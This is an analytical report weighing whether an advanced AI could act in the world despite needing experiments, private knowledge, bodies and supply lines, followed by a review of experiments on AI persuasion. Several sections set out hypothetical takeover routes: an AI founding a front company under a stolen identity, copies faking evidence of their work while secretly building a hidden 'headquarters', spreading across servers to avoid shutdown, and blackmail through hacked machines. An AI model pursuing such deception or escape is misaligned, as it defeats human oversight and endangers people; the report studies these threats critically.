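Under the same formula, a company that wanted to double its rate of progress through labour alone would need about 3.5 times as much labour. If it increased computing power in proportion, it would need only twice as much of each. On a logarithmic scale, labour would contribute 55% of that doubling and computing power 45%. If the 80% that METR attributes to AI came from labour and computing power in these proportions, the part due to AI's labour would be 55% of 80%, or 44%. This is in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half,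 which he says doesn't depend on this particular equation.

The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas worth testing, neither increase would have happened without AI, and a figure closer to METR's would be fair. But Tadepalli's figure is the better guide to what would happen if a government limited computing power for research, the kind of regulation he thinks his analysis favours. AI's labour would still be available, but researchers could run fewer experiments with it.

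The extra experiments are also an example of intelligence obtaining another input, although not in the way Bostrom imagined. The AI system's usefulness gave the company a reason to pay for more computing power. The system didn't earn or steal that power itself, and the company could stop paying for it. How far this can go depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers to that question from the same data.

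### Lee's argument from physical tests and private knowledge

The journalist Timothy Lee argues that experiments and hidden knowledge would also hold back a superintelligence. He set out much of his case in an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, when GPT-4 was still a leading model. In his example, a million AIs that think at 100 times human speed could design a new rocket much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and AI could do only so much to speed up those steps.

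One reader replied that physical tests are just a shortcut for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything. Lee answered that nobody will ever simulate a launch atom by atom. Engineers have to simplify, and they learn whether they have simplified correctly by comparing the simulation with a real test. Even if the simplifications are correct, a rocket that flies in simulation may fail in reality because a supplier gave inaccurate specifications for a part.

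The reader then pointed to skyscrapers. Even a completely new design stands up the first time, without prototypes being built and collapsing first, because engineers have detailed models and a long record of past results. Lee accepts that better simulations reduce the number of tests, so the reader asked why enough data could reduce it to one but never to zero.

A design can in principle succeed without any tests of its own, and skyscrapers prove that this sometimes happens. But a new skyscraper uses steel, concrete and soil whose behaviour others have measured many times. The reader's argument is strong for designs close to what people have already built, and gets weaker as designs move away from it. GPT-5's 36,000 reactions show how much can remain unknown even in a well-studied area of biochemistry. The reader's last point is better. A dangerous AI would not have to avoid tests altogether,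 only to finish them before people could respond. Whether it could do that would depend on how long the tests take and who might notice them.

Lee's other argument is about unpublished knowledge. Much of what an industry knows is spread in small pieces across many organisations, and some is tacit, meaning the workers who have it couldn't put it into words. Rephrasing existing text to make more training data doesn't help, because only contact with the outside world brings in anything new. An AI could ask people, but Lee doubts it would learn much faster than a human would. A company would probably tell its employees to stop answering if a stranger started asking them oddly specific questions.

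Some readers thought he underestimated what an AI could do with public knowledge alone. A researcher may need ten years to reach the frontier of one narrow field, so few people know several fields well enough to combine them. An AI that had reached the frontier of every field could probably find many new ideas. Another reader doubted that large organisations would be so quick to spot a suspicious stranger, given how often their employees fall for fraudulent emails.

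The most important reply is that an AI may work inside the companies that hold the scattered knowledge Lee describes. One reader observed that companies were already starting to run AIs specialised on their own data. An AI that handles a manufacturer's maintenance records and customer complaints learns which parts fail, which is information that journals don't publish. A system working in thousands of companies would come across much of this knowledge through its ordinary work. It might also pick up some tacit knowledge by observing skilled workers do things they can't explain.

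METR's visit to Anthropic supports both sides. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the most valuable facts about AI research are therefore private, as Lee would expect, and a rival's AI can't learn them from the published report. But AI systems that help with Anthropic's research may work with such facts every day.

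A widely used AI might not be able to put all this knowledge together. A copy that works for one company normally has no access to the data another copy uses at a competitor, and a model doesn't automatically retain information from one job to the next. Companies that pay for AI also have good reason to forbid pooling their secrets. The developer would have to collect the data with their agreement, or the copies would have to share it without permission. In either case, the obstacle is getting access to facts that already exist.

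## Does lacking a body keep an AI from acting?

An AI system that has the facts it needs may still have to get something moved, built or repaired. It can act directly only by sending signals, so its physical effect depends on what receives them. The receiver may be a robot, a connected machine such as a pump or a car, or a person whom the AI pays, manages or deceives.

How much physical help an AI needs depends on the task. It can have a physical effect by getting one valve to close or one courier to deliver a parcel. Surviving without human labour is far harder, because machines would have to generate electricity, repair power lines and eventually make new chips.

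| Route | Causing an effect | Surviving without human labour |
|---|---|---|
| Connected machines | Quick, but limited to what the machine can already do | They may keep running for a while, but they can't repair themselves |
| Robots | Possible wherever there are suitable robots | Robots would have to maintain everything, including one another |
| People | Possible almost anywhere, even for unfamiliar tasks | Impossible by definition |

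### Ricón's scenario without new science

In 2022 José Luis Ricón asked, in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, whether AI would still be dangerous if most of the science fiction about it turned out to be wrong. He thought that stories about AI inventing advanced nanotechnology overnight led many people to dismiss the whole subject. So he gave his imaginary AI much less to work with:

- Nanotechnology can do nothing that living cells don't already do, and no new discovery gives the AI a radical advantage. Its weapons would look familiar to today's engineers.
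- The AI can improve itself a little, but it starts out close to the best that anyone could build.
- It can manipulate people only as well as the most skilled human con artist.

He gives the AI a destructive goal and no safeguards because he wants to know whether it could win, and he leaves aside why it would try.

The AI's remaining advantages are speed, memory and planning. It can do any mental task that a living person can, 100 times faster. It knows all public data from the start and forgets nothing it learns. It can also work out plans too complicated for people to make in a reasonable time. Ricón compares it to a company as big as Google whose employees all think at that speed, remember everything and share thoughts directly. He thinks such a company could threaten humanity's survival given enough time.

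In one of Ricón's examples, the AI registers a company online under a stolen identity and hires an assistant to do whatever must be done in person. The assistant doesn't meet the founder, who is supposedly a reclusive engineer with inherited money and a wish to build robots. Invented colleagues in the staff chat make the company look bigger than it is. Eventually the robots are good enough to run the factory alone. Ricón sees several weaknesses in this plan. Employees might talk about how remarkably fast the work was going, somebody would eventually notice a factory with no workers, and building everything legally might take too long.

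Human fraudsters already do much of what the plan requires before the robots take over, but the robots themselves are the hard part. Ricón accepts that without nanotechnology an AI needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots, and he isn't sure anyone can develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. He argues convincingly that an AI without a body could do serious harm, but less convincingly that it could manage without people afterwards.

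The scenario also depends heavily on its setting. The same AI could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and might not do much in 17th-century London. In a modern society it can rent computing power, open accounts and hold video meetings without anybody knowing who is behind them. Ricón concludes that it may be more practical to make society harder to attack, for instance through better computer security, than to make AI systems safe. Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed a draft, compared this to dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller motorway barriers. Vendrov is probably right that this approach would be expensive, but better computer security would also protect people from human criminals.

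### Karnofsky's population of copies

Holden Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes, also from 2022, relies on the number of AIs instead of their speed. He imagines AIs with roughly the abilities of a person who works remotely from a computer. He assumes the first such system appears around 2036 and takes far more computing to train than to run. Whoever trained it could then use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

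The estimate behind this figure, as Ricón reports it, is 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each running copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies is:

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million

The AI copies would outnumber US armed forces personnel, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1, and would equal between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. They could also earn money to rent more hardware.

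Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He imagines an enormous and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization and can reach it only through the internet. We would be right to worry, he says, because they could make money, recruit allies on Earth and operate robots and military equipment remotely.

Karnofsky takes more seriously the objection that people could switch off the servers. To prevent this, the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies could rent it for them, so that it officially belonged to people and the authorities had trouble recognizing the danger. Or the AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing its work. He expects them to behave well most of the time while companies spread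 them through the economy, much as a discontented population may keep quiet until a revolution has a chance. A headquarters with enough weapons and allies might then deter attack, as some small countries do.

Ricón doubts that so many copies could run, because each one needs memory as well as computing power. He says GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 1,024 chips with up to 32 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips could perform enough operations to run around 100,000 copies, but GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so only about 90 copies would fit in memory. That estimate is too low, because AI companies routinely serve many users at once with one loaded copy of a model. Each extra conversation still needs some memory, so the realistic number is somewhere in between. Ricón doesn't think the dispute matters much, since he considers one fast system with good plans dangerous enough.

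Memory also affects where an AI could hide. Ricón argues that advanced models would be too large for ordinary home computers, so protecting a few data centres well could close off most of the places they might go. His reviewers replied that developers keep finding ways to shrink models, and that work can be divided between distant sites. In one simulation, training a large model over the internet was 1.3 to 3.5 times slower, and slowest when the chips were spread across eight cities on three continents. That slowdown is significant, but an AI could tolerate it if it didn't need to finish quickly.

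Karnofsky's copies can do a great deal of thinking, but people or machines still have to build the headquarters. His comparison with another planet also leaves out how much control people have over the connection. If people identified the accounts and servers involved, they could shut them down. But by then the same servers might be running payrolls, deliveries and hospitals, so disconnecting everything would hurt people too.

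### Connected machines

The quickest way to cause a physical effect is through machines that already take commands. Ricón lists several cases in which human attackers have done this. In 2010, the Stuxnet malware destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In 2021, a US pipeline operator paid about $5 million to resume operations after an attack, and a Brazilian meat company paid $11 million. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents have also broken into outside computer systems.

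But breaking into a computer lets an attacker control only what that computer runs. Operators generally keep the controls of nuclear power stations off the internet, for example, although Stuxnet showed that isolation can fail when staff are careless. The attacker is also limited to what the connected machines can do, and so can close a pipeline remotely but can't repair a crack in it. Connected machines therefore give an AI more power to disrupt things than to build them, which may be enough for it to blackmail people but not to survive on its own.

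### Robots in 2026

Factories had a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). The world average was 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. Even South Korea, which has the highest density, had only about one for every nine. Most of these machines are specialized, and people bring them parts, change their tools and repair them.

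Humanoid robots, which have arms and legs and could in principle use equipment designed for people, are far rarer. Three estimates put shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100 (TechNode, *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments*, 2026), more than 22,000 (Counterpoint Research, *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026) and nearly 25,000 (IDC, reported in Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Shipments then accelerated, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's report on Counterpoint's latest count, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* [Global shipments of humanoid robots exceeded 38,000 units] (2026).

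| Type of robot | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | 5 million | 2025 | IFR |
| Industrial robots newly installed | More than 600,000 | 2025 | IFR |
| Professional service robots shipped | Almost 250,000 | 2025 | IFR |
| Humanoid robots shipped | About 19,100 to 25,000 | First half of 2026 | TechNode, Counterpoint Research, Koetsier |
| Humanoid robots shipped | More than 16,000 | Third quarter of 2026 | Vedomosti |

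Few of the humanoids do work that an AI would need for its survival. By Counterpoint Research's count, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Manufacturing, warehouses and logistics together received about 4,000 robots in six months. TechNode seems to contradict this by reporting that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but the categories may differ. A robot that a shopping centre rents to dance for customers could be counted as either commercial use or entertainment.

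Shipments also don't show whether a robot can cope with an unfamiliar task. The robot maker Galbot announced successful tests on the production lines of the battery company CATL, and Counterpoint Research describes these tests as evidence that Galbot's robots adapt quickly to new surroundings. It also says that practical solutions are emerging for standardized jobs such as sorting and inspection, and that a breakthrough in broader flexibility may be close. A successful test shows that a robot can do a task once, but a factory owner also needs to know how often the robot fails.

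In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee agree that humanoid robots are not yet very useful but disagree about why. Cotra, a researcher at METR, suspects the bigger problem is the AI that controls them, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Lee, a journalist, emphasizes the limits of their bodies more. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to lift something without crushing it. Robot parts, such as an elbow motor, may also need replacing soon, whereas people can work for decades.

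If Cotra is right, intelligence is the limit even for much physical work, and a better model could make thousands of existing robots useful at once. In Lee's view, a better model would not be enough without better hardware. He allows that one can partly substitute for the other, since cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

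### How fast robot numbers could grow

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. If shipments doubled every year from 50,000, they would total 100 million by the end of 2036. If they kept tripling, they would pass that total in 2033. The forecast in TechNode of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030 implies slower growth, about 70% a year. If that rate continued, the total would reach 100 million in 2039.

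These calculations assume that people keep finding uses for the robots and that the robots last. Few businesses would buy a robot that wears out in a week. Lee is also cautious because of the delivery robots he saw on pavements six years earlier. They already worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs and low profits. AgiBot, the largest humanoid manufacturer, had built 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The company describes laboratory prototypes, mass production, supply chains and long-term maintenance as separate challenges.

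An AI could help with many of these challenges by designing better motors or organizing factories, but somebody would still have to build what it designed, as with Lee's rocket.

### People as an AI's hands

People are the most versatile substitute for a body, and AI systems already direct some human work. In OpenAI and Ginkgo's experiments on making proteins, GPT-5 designed the reactions and laboratory staff loaded the materials. The staff did this because their employer had decided to run the experiments. This arrangement is the simplest way for an AI to get human help, and people can stop it.

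An AI acting on its own behalf would have to find people to help it. Ricón points out that people already trust strangers on the internet with large sums. OlympusDAO, a cryptocurrency project whose founder is known only as "Zeus", was once worth more than a billion dollars. But it was an unusual success among many projects, so it shows only that anonymity doesn't rule out such trust. How well AI systems can persuade people to act is a separate question, though an AI that paid its helpers on time might not need to persuade them much.

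In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the leading models, could not yet run a vending machine profitably. She attributes AI agents' lower success on long, open-ended projects to weaknesses in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Both abilities count as intelligence in the sense used here, so this failure doesn't support the view that lacking a body is the limit. Newer models have also overtaken Claude Opus 4.5 since then.

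Even a willing helper may be unable to carry out the AI's instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a set of practical tasks without human guidance. All of them could use ordinary websites, and 77 could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

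AI help made no significant difference to how many people finished the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6. There were also signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though that estimate is also uncertain.

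The models' errors also held people back, so the result doesn't prove that physical skill matters more than knowledge. The models often gave wrong answers on the most technical task, and participants struggled to get accurate advice from them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one. The results might have been better if the AI had watched through a camera and corrected each movement, or if the participants had been experienced technicians instead of beginners.

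The trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since assessed newer ones against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, for known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. These ratings guide the company's precautions, but finding out whether beginners can now do more in a laboratory would require repeating the trial with current models.

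### Supply lines

Critics argue that even if an AI used machines and helpers to defeat humanity, it would then have trouble supplying itself. A war or an epidemic that disabled governments would probably also stop the shipments of fuel, spare parts and chips that the AI needed. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that killing everyone would be suicide for such a system, because people run the power plants and replace their broken parts. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, last about five to seven years, and each stage of their manufacture depends on a few companies in different parts of the world.

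Planned Obsolescence describes what an AI population would need to keep growing if every human suddenly died. Robots would first have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. For a while, the AIs could make more copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. They would also have to find replacements for materials that ran out, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

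Cotra thinks this could be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. They disagree partly about robots and partly about knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but all the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the workers' knowledge is tacit.

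Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI systems on those jobs, because automating a step that holds up chip production would be very profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI might work from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This second reply is plausible if the AI has plenty of time and spare equipment, but less so if its power supply is about to fail.

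Some defenders of the takeover argument think the AI could survive on much less. They imagine a system left with one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each set runs another copy of the AI. The panels need no power grid and can last for decades, so the AIs might have a long time to rebuild industry. They could also choose simpler, slower ways to make chips than would be viable in a competitive market.

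This is a fair reply to the claim that an AI would necessarily die soon after its makers. But two robots with a salvaged chip would be extremely vulnerable, and the story works only because no people are left to interfere. An AI that needs large data centres to outthink humanity would have to keep them powered and cooled throughout the conflict. If it could run on scattered chips, logistics would protect people much less. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs.

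Radically new technology could bypass most supply lines. Cotra is reluctant to rule out that a superintelligence could direct laboratory research to build tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find such a technology, but says it might take decades to develop. Ricón's assumptions exclude this possibility.

### How many people an AI would still need

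An AI might need far fewer people long before it could survive without any. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She suggests watching for intermediate stages, such as one where a thousand unskilled workers, wearing head cameras and getting instructions through earpieces, could do whatever the robots couldn't.

Lee expects something like this to become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people entirely, but thinks it would take tens of millions of workers. The remaining jobs would be spread around the world. If a necessary material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when a machine gets stuck. He expects companies to use specialized robots for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than buying a humanoid. At 99%, a mine that once needed 1,000 workers would need ten, but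 it would still stop if those ten stayed home.

This dependence gives people more protection against extinction than against takeover. Ricón expects an AI to avoid releasing a deadly epidemic while it still needs human workers, though it might threaten to release one. Planned Obsolescence adds that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while people continued to do essential physical jobs. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, and their subjects have often been unable to use this against them. To use it against a hostile AI, workers would have to know they were serving one, and enough of them would have to refuse at the same time.

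Refusal also becomes less effective as fewer workers are needed. An AI that depended on tens of millions of workers would need the cooperation of much of society, but one that depended on a few hundred could rely on volunteers or people it had threatened. Cotra would like someone to map every stage of AI production and track how many people it still requires. Companies already have commercial reasons to reduce that number, so it could fall without any AI planning it.

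## Do AI systems persuade better than people in experiments?

An AI that needs people's help can pay or threaten them, but persuading them may take fewer resources. Bostrom's account of social manipulation suggests that persuasion depends mainly on insight into people. If so, a more intelligent system should persuade better because it understands its listeners better. Experiments with more than 100,000 people have measured how persuasive AI models are, and some also examined what makes them persuasive.

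In most of these experiments, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then have a typed conversation with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, while a control group chats about something neutral or not at all. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups. In an early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed the evidence with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell by about 20%.

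### Bigger models, better training and better prompts

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted readers' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 9. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

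Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the listener.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power for training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
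| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

The study's closest measure of intelligence is the computing power used to train a model, though this is a rough measure. The leading models shifted opinion by about 10.6 points. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept adding 1.59 points, doubling that effect would take more than four million times as much computing power. The trend is also uncertain among the best models. For those that companies had trained with their own methods, each tenfold increase added only 0.32 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

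Some of the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o may come from better reasoning, because the later stages of training can make a model more capable as well as more persuasive. The difference therefore doesn't prove that intelligence matters little.

The method that worked best for training open models used a second model, a version of GPT-4o, as a judge. At each turn, the judge predicted which of 12 or more possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and passed that one on. With this help, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems, though the small model's gain depended partly on the ability of the larger model judging its replies. Training models to imitate the most successful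 earlier conversations had no significant effect on their persuasiveness.

### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, and the most persuasive was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories, draw more on psychology and did worse than the simple instruction.

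The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models that companies had trained themselves.

A study of voters in *Nature* supports this. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. When they prevented the AI from using facts and evidence, its effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* and a second PsyPost report.

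The shifts in the US were modest. PsyPost reported nearly four points on a 100-point scale, while David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they were "on the order of a couple of percentage points". Either figure is larger than the usual effect of a campaign video. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, where the AI raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. This was presumably because people had less firm opinions about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

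More facts also brought more errors. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of all the AI's claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Using the judge to choose replies also slightly lowered the accuracy of the open models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 if they disagreed at first, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in their experiments.

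This approach seems to produce false claims without relying on them to persuade. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. The trade-off plausibly arises because a model that makes 25 claims in one conversation runs short of relevant true ones. Telling models to be truthful may not solve the problem. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the models in the voter study spread inaccuracies unevenly even with such instructions, because they had more information about some subjects than others.

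### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

These studies don't compare AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did, with 18,978 conversations. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The 6,923 people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

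| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 earlier conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours of training | 9.7 | 4.1 |

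The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect four points smaller than the AI's. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

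For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's mind and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant.

In the most informative test, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and their persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller. They tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

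This comparison comes close to testing what limits AI's influence, because the models stayed the same and only the amount and speed of their text changed. At full speed, the AI's average effect in these experiments was 13.9 points, so about 30% of it depended on writing more and faster than a person can.

In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted the success of human persuaders about as well as it predicted the AI's. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This contrasts with evidence cited in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two 2025 studies, that information is not the main way people persuade one another. Jillian Fisher, who studies AI and society,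 told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that nobody knew why reciting facts made chatbots more persuasive but not people. A possible explanation for the earlier results is that facts work for people too, but people can't type enough of them.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

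### Getting people to act

To gain much influence, an AI would usually have to change what people do as well as what they think. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI was clearly ahead. The canvassers also had to type, so they could not use their voices or physical presence. About four and a half months later, when participants were offered a new bonus, neither those who had talked to a canvasser nor those who had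 talked to the AI were detectably more generous.

Another set of experiments asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once, for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

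Learning did not explain signing the way it explained changes in opinion. Across the 15 versions of the first experiment, the amount participants said they had learned from the conversation had a correlation of 0.87 with attitude change, but its correlation with signing was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero. The second experiment gave much the same result. The prompt to provide facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies was the best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points.

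Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did, so the AI seems to have influenced different people in each case. A supporter who hasn't signed probably needs a reminder and a link more than another argument.

The differences between the eight strategies were fairly small, and even the weakest worked. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore suspect that the main obstacle is getting people into a conversation, which is easy in a paid study and may be hard elsewhere. Participants also sacrificed very little when they signed a petition or gave away part of a small bonus. None of them had to risk a job or break a law, as an AI's accomplices might.

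It is unclear whether speed explains the AI's success with donations. The AI was told to describe what a donation achieves, which is also a kind of information. But listeners rated it higher than the canvassers on every mechanism the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and help with planning the donation. The experiment also lacked a slowed-down AI for comparison, which had been useful in studying opinions.

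### Persuading without understanding the listener

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's April 2025 model o3 to test whether an AI needs insight into the person it is persuading. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, while the target knows only some. The target will choose a different proposal if the persuader reveals nothing or reveals everything. The persuader therefore has to disclose some facts and withhold others, and which ones to disclose depends on what the target already knows and cares about.

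The first target was a computer program that answered questions honestly, chose strictly according to its assigned values and ignored rhetoric. When persuaders had to ask about the program's values and knowledge, o3 succeeded in 6% of games, no better than chance, and people succeeded in 29%. When the game displayed this information from the start, o3 succeeded in 65% and people in 22%. So o3 could use the information very well, but was bad at working out that it needed to have it. In the games where it had to ask, o3 also disclosed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders.

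This weakness hardly mattered when the targets were people with their own opinions. The persuaders again had to ask about those opinions, and o3 succeeded in 43% of games and human persuaders in 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, o3 asked about the target's views or knowledge only 0.6 times per game, half as often as people did. Human targets often volunteer what they want, and they can also be swayed by arguments that would not have worked on the program. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuading people doesn't require a causal model of their minds. The result shows that o3 didn't need this kind of insight, though newer models may ask better questions.

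The pattern also appears with an older model, GPT-4. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes conversations about lifestyle choices in which GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as human persuaders. The people were better at asking questions about the listener, but GPT-4 was more persuasive, partly because it could suggest specific vegan brands or universities.

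Data about individuals have added little in most studies. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the listener's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. By contrast, an older study, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people gave higher ratings to political messages that matched their ideology and were willing to donate slightly more. But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, and those whose ideology it matches may already have agreed with it.

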